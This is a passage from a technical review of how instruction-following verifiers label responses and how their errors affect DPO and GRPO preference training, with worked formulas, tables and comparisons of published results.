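Weaker models fail at an earlier step, when deciding how to check each constraint. GPT-4o-mini listed all the constraints correctly for 734 of the 820 instructions, but for 508 it chose wrongly between code and a model for checking at least one constraint. For example, it might check whether a text is about education by searching for the word "education". These errors made it reject about three-quarters of compliant responses, and it would have done better as an ordinary judge.

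NSVIF's explanations may also help models revise their responses. In a small test, GPT-4.1 revised nine faulty responses, and NSVIF checked each revision. All nine passed in fewer than five rounds when GPT-4.1 was told which constraint it had violated. When it was told only that the response had failed, three of the nine still failed after 15 rounds. Because NSVIF also judged the revisions, the test only measures progress toward passing the verifier.

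### Labels, cost and unfamiliar constraints

| | Source of labels | Main cost | A new type of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Critic | DeepSeek-R1, filtered by models and code | About $4,000 for training data, then one pass of a 14B model per response | Add it to the checklist |
| TinyJudge | Gemini-3.0-Pro | Labeling and training for each type, then 69 ms per response | Train another classifier |
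| Rubric verifier | Human annotators | Verdicts on about 19,000 prompts, then a large model for every response | Add it to the rubric |
| NSVIF | None needed | About 159,000 input tokens per response with GPT-4.1 | Write a new function or prompt automatically |

The accuracy figures for these verifiers aren't comparable. IF-Critic's 0.866 and the rubric verifier's 0.728 come from different data and may have been averaged differently. TinyJudge's 0.852 is precision against a model's labels, and NSVIF's 94.8% is for whole responses.

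Training a verifier on another model's labels is cheap, but the teacher model's mistakes limit what the verifier can learn unless something else corrects them. IF-Critic outperformed its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, with the help of counting code and majority votes. TinyJudge uses Gemini's verdicts uncorrected, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that its classifiers will inherit Gemini's biases. Human labels avoid this problem but cost much more, and annotators make mistakes too.

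When Wen and colleagues scored responses to build preference pairs for other models, QwQ-32B, a large reasoning model, took about 13 times as long as IF-Critic. NSVIF is much less efficient, using about 160 times as many input tokens as a simple GPT-4.1 judge. Nearly all of the extra tokens come from writing and running code, since the version without code used only 1.5 times as many as the judge. NSVIF writes new checks for every response, so when a model writes many responses to the same instruction during training, a developer could probably avoid most of this token use by reusing the checks.

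None of the four verifiers was tested on a type of constraint deliberately left out of its training or design. Suppose a user asks for a poem whose lines begin with the letters of "OCTOBER". NSVIF can write a few lines of code to check this. IF-Critic and the rubric verifier would accept the constraint but have to check the letters without code, and code helped produce IF-Critic's training data only for length constraints. TinyJudge would need a new rule. If the user instead wants the poem to sound like a nervous witness, TinyJudge's style classifier may already cover it, while NSVIF has to rely on the same kind of prompted judge that caused most of its false negatives.

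## How verdicts become preference pairs, and how errors spread

A checklist gives each response a row of yes/no verdicts, but DPO needs one label saying which of two responses is better. Developers therefore need a rule for comparing two rows, and the rule affects how much damage a wrong verdict does.

### Three rules for comparing responses

For an instruction with *m* constraints, let *rⱼ(y)* be 1 if the verifier passes response *y* on constraint *j* and 0 otherwise. The product rule chooses a response that passes every constraint over one that fails at least one. The mean rule chooses the response that passes more constraints. Pareto dominance requires the chosen response to do at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one.

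$$\text{product}(y) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} r_j(y), \qquad \text{mean}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j(y)$$

$$y \succ y' \iff r_j(y) \ge r_j(y') \text{ for all } j \text{, and } r_j(y) > r_j(y') \text{ for some } j$$

Suppose a shop wants a product description that is under 50 words, states the price, has no exclamation marks and sounds playful.

| Response | Under 50 words | States the price | No exclamation marks | Playful | Product | Mean |
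|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 4/4 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 | 3/4 |
| C | yes | yes | no | no | 0 | 2/4 |
| D | no | no | yes | yes | 0 | 2/4 |

The product rule gives three pairs, with A chosen over each of the others. Pareto dominance gives the same three and adds B over C. The mean rule gives those four and adds B over D. This nesting holds in general, because every product pair is also a Pareto pair, and every Pareto pair has a gap in the mean.

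The extra pair from the mean rule is the riskiest. B meets more constraints than D, but only D is playful. DPO compares whole responses, so training on this pair also pushes the model towards a flat tone that the shop didn't want. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and a related one, in which two responses each meet a different three of six constraints and so have the same mean, although they differ on all six.

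The product rule avoids such conflicts but yields no pairs if no response is perfect. Pyatkin and colleagues used it to build 31,751 pairs from five models' responses to prompts with up to five constraints. The share of responses that passed every check ranged from 6% for Llama 3 8B to 26% for Qwen-72B. Of the prompts that models got completely right, 54% had only one constraint and 2% had five, so the rule leaves out many of the hard instructions that training is meant to help with. CRPL uses the same all-or-nothing standard.

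Pareto dominance doesn't guarantee a good label even when every verdict is right. Wen and colleagues built IF-RewardBench's pairs this way from human verdicts, but the annotators kept only 71.2% of them after review. They removed pairs in which both responses broke the same constraint but the rejected one broke it less severely, and pairs in which the rejected response was better written.

### Sampling and verifying

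Preference pairs are usually made by sampling several responses to one instruction, verifying them all, and pairing a high scorer with a low scorer. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following* for 48,000 synthetic prompts, each with four to six code-checkable constraints. They also tried a tree search that branches from partly written responses, so that the two responses in a pair share an opening. Those pairs gave small but consistent gains.

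This approach relies on the verifier to select both the preferred and the rejected response. Picking the highest-scoring response also favours responses that the verifier has overrated, and sampling more responses makes it more likely that at least one is overrated.

A wide gap between the two scores offers some protection against wrong verdicts. If the chosen response is really ahead by one constraint, one wrong verdict can produce a tie and two can reverse the order. Reversing a lead of three takes four. In Huang, Lin and colleagues' test, models trained on 5,000 pairs that differed on at least three constraints met 83.2% of the constraints in SysBench, a benchmark for following system prompts. Models trained on pairs that differed on only one constraint met 80.9%.

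They attribute the difference partly to judge errors. But Kim and colleagues also found that wide gaps generally worked better than narrow ones, even though their verdicts came from code, which probably made few mistakes. Wide gaps may therefore help mainly because the contrast is easier to learn. A mixture of wide and narrow gaps often did best in their experiments.

### Correcting a failed response

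Developers can ask a model to repair a faulty response instead of waiting for a perfect one. Huang, Lin and colleagues sampled five responses from Llama 3.1 8B for each of 5,000 queries, then had GPT-4o-mini revise the best one. The table shows how often each method produced a pair of a given quality. The last column covers their own method, described below.

| | Sampling | Revising the best response | Reversing constraints |
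|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in score | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Chosen response not worse on any constraint | 63% | 88% | 100% |
| Chosen response perfect, under five constraints | 59% | 81% | 100% |
| Chosen response perfect, five or more constraints | 23% | 28% | 100% |

Revision helped a lot on short checklists but little on long ones. Fixing one constraint can also break another. For example, adding the missing price to a 49-word description may push it over the word limit. If a pipeline assumes that the revised version is better, such cases produce conflicting or reversed pairs.

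The risk is greater when a small model corrects itself. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MuSC*, tested this on Llama 3 8B with two sets of instructions. The model's score on ComplexBench fell from 61.5 before training to 55.9 with one set and 60.8 with the other. They suggest the model couldn't correct its own responses to complex instructions.

### Changing the instruction instead

Other methods change the instruction so that the better response should be known in advance. MuSC splits an instruction into atomic constraints, removes some at random and rewrites the rest as a weaker instruction. The model answers both versions. Its answer to the full instruction becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected response, without a judge scoring either. Training uses the full instruction as the prompt for both.

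Two things can go wrong. The model may satisfy a removed constraint by chance, in which case both responses comply. It may also fail the full instruction, so the chosen response is faulty too. The paper's illustration contains this second error. The instruction asks for a four-line poem about the night that doesn't mention the moon or stars, but the chosen poem begins "Moonlight glows on still lakes". The pair is still ranked correctly, because the rejected poem mentions stars and has only three lines.

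The pairs were useful despite such errors. Before training, Llama 3 8B met every constraint in 24% of CFBench instructions. Training on pairs built from GPT-4's scores of sampled responses raised this to 25%, and training on MuSC's pairs raised it to 28%. MuSC's full method, which also gives some words more weight than others during training, reached 32%. Huang, Liu and colleagues argue that responses sampled from one model to the same instruction are often too similar to provide a clear contrast.

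Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, use two instructions and two responses. They start with an instruction *x₁* and a response *y₁* that an LLM judge gave full marks. A model then adds, deletes or revises constraints so that *y₁* should no longer comply, which gives *x₂*, and writes a new response *y₂* to it. The pipeline keeps *y₂* only if the judge gives it full marks, so this method still depends on a verifier. With *h(x, y)* for β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the loss is

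$$-\log \sigma\big(h(x_1,y_1) + h(x_2,y_2) - h(x_1,y_2) - h(x_2,y_1)\big)$$

Training makes the two matching combinations more likely relative to the two mismatched ones. But a response in a mismatched combination sometimes still complies with its prompt. If the model adds a constraint, *y₂* meets the longer list and therefore also complies with *x₁*. If the model deletes a constraint from a plain list, *y₁* still complies with *x₂*. Only a revision, such as changing four lines to six, can make both mismatched combinations wrong.

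The combined loss can tolerate this because it only trains the model to prefer *y₁* over *y₂* more strongly under *x₁* than under *x₂*, which is still reasonable if one of the two comparisons is a tie. Splitting the data into two ordinary DPO pairs would remove that tolerance.

To build ordinary DPO pairs for comparison, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write a response that followed the constraints less well than the original. The label is correct only if the model breaks a constraint, rather than writing a duller answer that still complies.

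Reverse preference optimisation (RPO), the method of Huang, Lin and colleagues, takes a sampled response and reverses every constraint that it failed. If the response is too long for "fewer than 200 words", the constraint becomes "at least 200 words". Any response can be made to meet all its constraints this way, and its lead over the other response in the pair usually grows. Suppose one response meets constraints A to D and the other meets D to F, so the first leads by one. After the developer reverses E and F, the first meets all six constraints and the second meets only D, so the lead is five.

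A manual check of 500 constraint reversals found 89.2% acceptable, including 4.0% with slight errors. Another 8.4% were wrong, and 2.4% of the constraints had no opposite. In one error, "must end with an exclamation mark" became "must end with a period", but a response ending in a question mark fails both. If three constraints need reversing and errors are independent, all three reversals are acceptable about 71% of the time.

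A correct reversal can also require behavior that nobody wants. In one example, an assistant must keep the topic vague so that users won't understand how it rates them.

### How errors grow with the checklist

Even a fairly accurate verifier can select many faulty responses when the checklist is long. Suppose a response meets each of *m* constraints with probability *p*, independently of the others. The verifier passes a met constraint with probability *s* and a violated one with probability *f*. A constraint gets a pass either because the response meets it and the verifier agrees, with probability *ps*, or because the verifier misses a violation, with probability *(1 − p)f*. Among passed constraints, the share that the response really meets is therefore *ps* divided by the sum of the two. For a response that passes all *m* checks to comply fully, this must hold every time:

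$$P(\text{complies} \mid \text{passes all}) = \left(\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}\right)^m$$

This example uses *p* = 0.746, the share of constraints that responses met in IF-RewardBench, with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.5. The values of *s* and *f* are illustrative, but 0.5 is close to GPT-4.1's miss rate in the IF-Critic data when given the whole checklist.

| Constraints | Responses that comply, *f* = 0.5 | Responses that comply, *f* = 0.05 |
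|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 98% |
| 5 | 44% | 92% |
| 10 | 19% | 84% |

Out of 100 responses to instructions with five constraints, about 23 meet all five. Each verifier passes about 18 of those. The stricter verifier also passes about two faulty responses, while the more lenient one passes about 23 faulty responses. The lenient verifier therefore gives a developer about twice as many passing responses, but more than half of them are faulty.

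False negatives matter less here, because they mostly reduce the number of usable responses. With *f* = 0.5, lowering *s* from 0.95 to 0.80 halves the number of responses that pass every check, but the share of passing responses that comply falls only from 44% to 38%. The model's ability has a larger effect. If the model meets each constraint only half the time, the share drops to 12% with the lenient verifier and 77% with the strict one. A verifier that works well on a strong model's responses may produce poor labels for a weak model.

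Reversing constraints changes this calculation. If RPO's judge wrongly fails a constraint, the pipeline reverses it, and a response that complied now violates the new instruction. The chosen response is perfect only if every verdict is right, which has probability

$$\big(ps + (1-p)(1-f)\big)^m$$

With five constraints, this gives 41% for the lenient verifier and 77% for the strict one, even if every reversal is worded correctly. RPO therefore removes conflicts between constraints but not verifier errors, and it is more sensitive to false negatives. The wider gap may still keep the order right.

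### When errors are correlated

The formula assumes independence, which is rarely realistic. If violations tend to occur together, selection works better than the formula predicts, because the verifier has several chances to catch a bad response. In the extreme case, where each response meets either all five constraints or none, about 99% of the responses that pass would comply, even with *f* = 0.5.

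Correlated verifier errors make a pass on every check less reliable. Suppose a judge passes every met constraint and misses half of all violations. If the misses are independent, 46% of the responses that pass all five checks meet all five constraints. If the judge instead catches every violation in half of the responses and none in the rest, the figure is 38%. A response with four violations would then pass half the time instead of one time in 16.

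Errors can also repeat across all the responses to an instruction. If a judge never detects a shift in tone, sampling more responses won't help, because none of the preference labels will reflect tone. In the faulty IFEval prompt that asked for at least six o's, the code required fewer than six. Any pair that differed only on that constraint would have the wrong label.

### Three kinds of faulty pair

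A wrong verdict doesn't always reverse a pair. The instruction about the fox asks for two sentences in correct English without the letter "e". The table shows the second sentence of each response, and we assume that the first complies.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Verifier's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | A cat naps on a warm mat. | A fox hops by a tall oak. | Fails the grammar of the rejected response |
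| Both violate | A fox hops near a lone tree. | Three deer sleep. | Overlooks the "e" in the chosen response |
| Reversed | A fox hops near a lone tree. | A fox hops by a tall oak. | Makes both of these mistakes |

When both responses comply, DPO makes a good response less likely and teaches the model an arbitrary preference, such as cats over foxes. When both violate, training on the pair may still improve compliance if the chosen response breaks fewer constraints, but it can also teach the model something irrelevant. When the pair is reversed, so that the chosen response violates and the rejected one complies, DPO directly rewards the violation.

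The same model shows how common each kind would be. Assume that the product rule picks a response that passes all five checks and pairs it with an independent one that fails at least one. A small share of the rejected responses really comply, namely

$$\frac{p^m - (ps)^m}{1 - \big(ps + (1-p)f\big)^m}$$

This is about 9% for the lenient verifier and 6% for the strict one, which leads to the following mix of pairs:

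| | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen complies, rejected violates | 40% | 86% |
| Both comply | 4% | 6% |
| Both violate | 51% | 8% |
| Reversed | 5% | under 1% |

In this example, a lenient verifier's main error is producing a preference between two bad responses. This happens about ten times as often as reversing a pair, which is the error that most theory about noisy labels deals with.

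### Correcting DPO for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each pair has a correct order and that noise swaps it with a fixed probability ε below one half. Let *L* be the DPO loss for the pair as labeled and *L′* the loss with the two responses swapped. Their corrected loss is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

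It works because its average over the noise equals the loss that clean labels would give. With probability 1 − ε the label is right, and the numerator is (1 − ε)*L* − ε*L′*, where *L* is now the loss for the correct order and *L′* the loss for the reversed order. With probability ε the label is wrong, and *L* and *L′* swap. In the average, the *L′* terms cancel and the *L* terms add up to (1 − 2ε)*L*, so dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves *L*.

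An earlier method, conservative DPO, uses (1 − ε)*L* + ε*L′* instead. It makes the model less confident in each label, but its average doesn't equal the clean loss. During training, conservative DPO raises the model's confidence in a label until it reaches 1 − ε, and lowers it if it goes higher. The corrected loss keeps raising the confidence and relies on the errors to cancel out over many pairs.

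For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. Because the bound also shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, keeping it constant takes about 2.8 times as much data at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as much at 40%. The correction also requires a value for ε. The theory assumes this value is known, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it on held-out data.

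### Why verifier errors do not fit

Verifiers don't flip labels at random. A judge may be reliable on format and poor on style, so pairs decided by style have a higher flip rate. If the real rate for one group of pairs is *e*, but training uses a single ε for all of them, the average corrected loss for that group is

$$\frac{(1 - e - \varepsilon)L + (e - \varepsilon)L'}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

When *e* equals ε, this reduces to *L*, as intended. When *e* is above one half, the wrong order gets more weight than the right one, whatever ε the developer chose. More data of the same kind won't help, because the errors don't cancel out. The correction also doesn't help with pairs in which both responses comply or both violate, since these may have no correct order to recover.

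*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives experimental evidence that the type of label noise matters. It trained a small model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data after flipping labels according to response length, which created a bias towards shorter answers. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO. A verifier that overlooks violations in long responses could create a similar bias.

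Robust methods can also lower performance when the labels are good. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), plain DPO scored 55.0 with clean labels, ahead of Dr.DPO at 40.0 and the paper's own method at 35.3. With moderate noise, the paper's method scored highest at 63.9, followed by Dr.DPO at 54.8 and plain DPO at 45.0. A developer therefore needs some idea of how noisy the labels are before choosing a method.

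*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) drops the assumption of a single flip rate and lets the two possible labels have different rates, as when an annotator always prefers the response from GPT-4 to the one from GPT-3.5. It shows that this case is equivalent to having one rate. But the rates still don't depend on what the responses contain, so this noise model doesn't cover a judge that makes more errors on particular constraints.

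Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the probability that each pair's label is flipped. The estimate depends on the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to the model, and how strongly the model already prefers one response. A pair with an estimated probability of one half has no effect on training, and the method reverses the label if the probability is higher. Estimating each pair separately is closer to how verifiers fail, but length and predictability are weak evidence of whether a judge misread a particular constraint.

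*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also allows for ties by dividing each pair's weight among three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or neither response is clearly better. The last includes pairs in which both responses are good or both are bad. When the researchers replaced up to 30% of the pairs with ones whose responses had equal scores, PLC-DPO's lead over plain DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

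PLC-DPO divides the weight according to whether the model in training agrees with the label. With 20% of labels swapped at random, it gave a swapped pair a higher "reversed" weight than an unswapped one about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this signal may be unreliable when the model and its frozen reference share systematic errors. That could easily happen with constraints. If the model and the judge both miss the "e" in "lone", the model will agree with the wrong label.

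*PORT* (2026) notes that filtering out suspicious pairs may discard a whole pair when only some of its words are at fault. Checklist verdicts could make filtering more precise, because they show which constraints decided each label. A developer could estimate *s* and *f* for each type of constraint from a small hand-labeled sample, then keep pairs that differ on word count and drop those that differ only on a type the judge often gets wrong.

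## What label accuracy does to models trained on the pairs

The most direct test of how verdict errors affect training comes from CRPL, which writes a separate checking function for each constraint. Li and colleagues labeled training data with three verifiers and trained a model on each set of labels. The most accurate verifier produced the best model. The other two made about the same number of errors, but the one that never passed a response that violated a constraint produced the better model.

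### One method, three verifiers

CRPL builds preference pairs by changing one constraint in an instruction. Suppose the original asks for at least five bullet points and the changed version asks for three to seven. A response with nine bullet points complies only with the original, one with four complies only with the changed version, and one with six complies with both. Under the original instruction, the responses with nine and six points can each be chosen over the one with four. Under the changed version, the responses with four and six can each be chosen over the one with nine. The verifier sorts responses into these groups, so a wrong verdict can mark a response as chosen when it should be rejected, or the reverse.

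Li and colleagues counted errors on a language model's responses to 108 IFEval prompts, treating the verdicts of IFEval's own code as correct. By that standard, 81 responses complied and 27 did not. They compared CRPL's separate functions with a single function for the whole instruction and with an LLM judge that gave one overall verdict. They then used each verifier to build pairs from IFEval's other 433 prompts and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those pairs.

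In the table, precision is the share of passed responses that really comply, and recall is the share of compliant responses that pass.

| | Separate functions | Single function | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 66 | 47 | 52 |
| False positives | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| True negatives | 27 | 27 | 23 |
| False negatives | 15 | 34 | 29 |
| Wrong verdicts | 13.9% | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| Violations passed | 0% | 0% | 14.8% |
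| Precision | 100% | 100% | 92.9% |
| Recall | 81.5% | 58.0% | 64.2% |
| Trained model, instruction-level accuracy | 85.4% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| Trained model, constraint-level accuracy | 89.2% | 88.7% | 85.8% |

Before training, the model's instruction-level accuracy was 71.2%, so training on even the judge's labels improved it a great deal. Replacing separate functions with single ones added 19 false negatives and lowered the trained model's accuracy by 1.4 points. Replacing single functions with the judge removed five false negatives, added four false positives, and lowered accuracy by another 3.2 points. If these differences are real, a false positive lowers the model's accuracy far more than a false negative does.

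The comparison between single functions and the judge is somewhat like a controlled test, because the two verifiers would supply rejected responses with the same error rate and differ mainly in the chosen ones. Of the 61 responses that the single functions failed, 34 (56%) actually complied, as did 29 of the 52 (56%) that the judge failed. Among the responses that the judge passed, about 7% were violations.

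### Problems with the comparison

Li and colleagues averaged results over four responses to each of the 108 test prompts. The three instruction-level scores correspond to 369, 363 and 349 compliant responses out of 432, so single functions and the judge differ by 14 responses, or 3.2 points. The standard error of each score is about 1.8 points if the four responses to a prompt are independent, and about 3.7 points if they always pass or fail together. Testing all three models on the same prompts removes some of this noise from the comparison, but the 3.2-point gap could still be chance. The 1.4-point gap between the top two scores is even weaker evidence of a difference. Li and colleagues also give only one score per verifier and do not report how much scores would vary across repeated training runs.

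The error counts are small too. If the judge and the functions were equally likely to pass a violation, all four disagreements would go in the same direction about one time in eight. Zero false positives among 27 violations is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 10%.

The reference labels may also favour code-based checks. IFEval's checks and a generated function may both count anything between spaces as a word. If a judge counts words the way a reader would, it could pass a response that both programs fail, and the comparison would record a false positive. Training and test prompts use the same 25 types of constraint, so the scores don't show whether better labels help a model follow unfamiliar constraints.

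A larger problem is that the paper's main results table gives 90.7% for CRPL, not 85.4%. Both figures are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on IFEval with separate functions as the verifier. The model that scored 90.7% was trained with DPO. Li and colleagues also tried KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, but that model scored 82.4%, so switching to KTO doesn't explain the 85.4% either. Another of their tests gives 81.3% for the full method, probably because that test uses only pairs from partially overlapping instructions.

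Li and colleagues don't explain the 85.4%. The verifier comparison may have used fewer pairs, which could explain the figure, since their scores rise with the amount of training data. If the number of pairs was the same for all three verifiers, the comparison would still be fair. But the unexplained gap of 5.3 points is larger than the 4.6 points between the best and worst verifiers, so some unreported difference in set-up may matter more than the choice of verifier. The paper also doesn't report how many pairs each verifier produced. A verifier that rejects 42% of compliant responses leaves fewer to choose from, so the model trained on its pairs may have had less data or easier instructions.

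### Why false positives might cost more

The counts suggest one explanation. Suppose a developer picks a passed response and a failed one at random, with the error rates in the table above. The resulting pairs would be:

| | Separate functions | Single function | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen complies, rejected violates | 64% | 44% | 41% |
| Both comply | 36% | 56% | 52% |
| Both violate | 0% | 0% | 3% |
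| Reversed | 0% | 0% | 4% |

This simplifies CRPL's actual sampling, but it shows why the two errors affect training differently. False negatives alone can't reverse a pair, because a reversed pair needs a chosen response that violates the instruction. They only add pairs in which both responses are good, and these weaken the training signal but don't reverse it.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that makes this more precise. If π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and the two are sampled independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

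$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Let *a* be the share of chosen responses that violate the instruction and *c* the share of rejected responses that comply. Assume also that compliant responses look alike on both sides, and so do violating ones. The ratio in brackets is then (1 − *a*)/*c* for a compliant response and *a*/(1 − *c*) for a violating one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a compliant response by

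$$\left(\frac{(1-a)(1-c)}{a\,c}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The fraction is the number of correct pairs divided by the number of reversed pairs, and it is about 10 for the judge. Pairs in which both responses comply or both violate cancel out. For both kinds of function, *a* is zero, so training could raise compliance without limit, however many good responses are on the rejected side.

The formula treats *a* and *c* symmetrically, so false positives aren't worse in general. They are worse here because more than half of the rejected responses already comply, so a chosen response that violates the constraint is more likely than not to form a reversed pair. The formula also describes only the end point of training, where even a fraction of 10 would lead to almost perfect compliance because β is usually well below 1. Real training stops much earlier, so the formula can't predict a 3.2-point gap.

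Pan and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than that of the rejected ones. Better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, whatever the quality of the rejected ones. When they kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the rejected ones, performance changed little. This fits the CRPL result, because false positives put faulty responses among the chosen ones.

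### The contrast between chosen and rejected responses

An earlier study found almost the opposite for constraints. In 2024, Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs in which each response met a set number of code-checked constraints. They kept the number of pairs and prompts the same throughout. The model scored 71.7 on IFEval before training. These are its scores after training on prompts with four constraints, using ordinary sampling.

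| Constraints met by chosen response | Constraints met by rejected response | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 78.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 74.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 77.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 74.1 |

When the chosen response met every constraint, using a rejected response that met three constraints instead of one lowered the score by five points. But when the chosen response met three more constraints than the rejected one, a chosen response that broke one constraint was as useful as a perfect one. Kim and colleagues conclude that this gap matters more than how correct either response is, provided the chosen one is reasonably good.

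The rejected responses also contributed a lot. In another of their experiments, fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the IFEval score to 74.8, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 78.7. This is hard to reconcile with the view that rejected responses barely matter in DPO.

Pan and colleagues' formula is consistent with part of this. If the chosen and rejected distributions are nearly the same, the ratio is close to 1 everywhere and the model has little to learn from. Kim and colleagues' narrow pairs may be close to this case. Pan and colleagues' rejected responses, however, may have stayed clearly different from the chosen ones even as their quality changed.

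The two studies imply that a false positive is most harmful when it reverses a pair or removes most of its contrast. A judge might overlook the one violation in a response that meets three of four constraints, but if the rejected response meets none, the pair may still train the model to prefer the better response. All-or-nothing labels don't record how far apart two responses are, so a developer can't use them to tell which false positives are most harmful.

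Mixing wide and narrow gaps gave inconsistent results. With four constraints per prompt, adding pairs with narrower gaps raised the IFEval score from 78.5 to 80.0 in one set of runs. With five, it lowered the score from 78.9 to 78.5.

### When strict labels cost too much data

A stricter verifier can reduce false positives, but it usually increases false negatives and leaves less training data. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* tested this trade-off with AutoIF, in which several generated functions check each response. The trained model improved as the share of functions a response had to pass rose to 80%, then got worse at higher thresholds. The test used ordinary fine-tuning examples, not preference pairs, so the decline probably reflects lost data rather than correct responses being labeled as rejected.

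In AutoIF's preference pairs, a chosen response must pass more than half of the functions, and a rejected one must fail all of them. AutoIF doesn't use responses in between. Requiring a rejected response to fail every function prevents a single overly strict function from causing a correct response to be rejected, but it doesn't help if all the functions share the same mistake.

Losing pairs may lower the trained model's accuracy only slightly. A model trained on 1/64 of AutoIF's roughly 15,000 preference pairs, generated with GPT-4, met every constraint in nearly 55% of IFEval prompts under loose checking. Training on all the pairs raised this to 59.3%, so each doubling of the data added about 0.7 points on average. If false negatives removed half the pairs at random, the score would drop by about that much.

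However, they rarely remove pairs at random. A faulty function can reject every response to one instruction, which removes that instruction from the data. Pan and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of training, that DPO can't make a good response more likely if the data never includes it. A model might therefore never learn a type of constraint that the verifier always fails. But Kim and colleagues found that models trained on prompts with four constraints did better than those trained on prompts with six, even when the test prompts had six, so losing the hardest instructions may do less harm than losing a whole type of constraint.

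### Training with IF-Critic's labels

In a larger comparison, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 18,500 complex instructions with scores from IF-Critic, QwQ-32B or Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model. For DPO, they sampled ten responses per instruction and paired the highest scorer with the lowest. For GRPO, they sampled 32 and used all the scores.

The EvalCritic test set comes from the same pool of instructions, so it gives the best estimate of how accurate the training labels were. By the calculation used earlier for prompted judges, IF-Critic caught about 77% of the test set's violations and wrongly failed 5% of met constraints. QwQ-32B caught 56% and wrongly failed 5% when it saw the whole checklist. When it saw one constraint at a time, it caught 72% and wrongly failed 17%. Skywork-Reward-V2 picked the fully compliant response in 57% of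 EvalCritic's pairs, where chance is 50%.

Each cell in the table gives the Qwen model's score, then the Llama model's. The Multi-IF scores are averages over the three turns of a conversation. The CFBench and SysBench scores are the percentage of instructions for which the model met every constraint.

| | Multi-IF | CFBench | SysBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1 / 64.7 | 46 / 32 | 35.7 / 37.3 |
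| DPO, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 64.7 / 68.8 | 53 / 38 | 38.6 / 47.5 |
| DPO, QwQ-32B | 67.8 / 71.5 | 50 / 41 | 41.3 / 47.0 |
| DPO, IF-Critic | 68.8 / 72.5 | 52 / 41 | 44.8 / 49.0 |
| GRPO, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 62.8 / 67.3 | 50 / 42 | 44.5 / 60.0 |
| GRPO, QwQ-32B | 64.9 / 72.5 | 54 / 44 | 59.3 / 62.3 |
| GRPO, IF-Critic | 69.3 / 74.1 | 59 / 50 | 66.8 / 66.4 |

Under DPO, IF-Critic's advantage over QwQ-32B was small, averaging 1.6 points over six comparisons and ranging from zero on CFBench with Llama to 3.5 points on SysBench with Qwen. Under GRPO, IF-Critic led in all six comparisons, by an average of 4.8 points.

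Much of this difference arises because GRPO improved the models more overall. Summed over the six comparisons, training on QwQ-32B's labels produced 81% of the improvement from IF-Critic's labels under DPO and 73% under GRPO. Relative to the gains, accuracy therefore seems to matter only somewhat more under GRPO. One reason may be that DPO used only the best and worst of ten responses, whose scores are usually far enough apart that an error or two won't reverse their order, whereas GRPO also used the scores in between.

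Under DPO, the general reward model's labels surprisingly gave Qwen the highest CFBench score of the three, 53%, but they gave Llama the lowest. The reward model's scores may reflect general qualities, such as completeness, that also help a response meet its constraints. GPT-4o, which judged the CFBench responses, may also favour well-written answers. On Multi-IF, where code checks the responses, the reward model's labels gave the worst results in all four comparisons.

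These results support using more accurate labels, but they can't show whether false positives do more harm than false negatives. IF-Critic catches more violations than QwQ-32B in either mode and wrongly fails about as many met constraints, or fewer. Skywork-Reward-V2 differs from both in what it measures and in how often it is wrong.

### The same checks with different training methods

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with DPO and GRPO, using the same prompts and checking functions for both. They started from two versions of Tulu 3 8B, one that had only been through ordinary fine-tuning and one that had also been through DPO training on general preferences.

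| | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| After DPO on the checks | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After GRPO on the checks | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Model with earlier DPO training | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| After DPO on the checks | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After GRPO on the checks | 89.7 | 30.6 |

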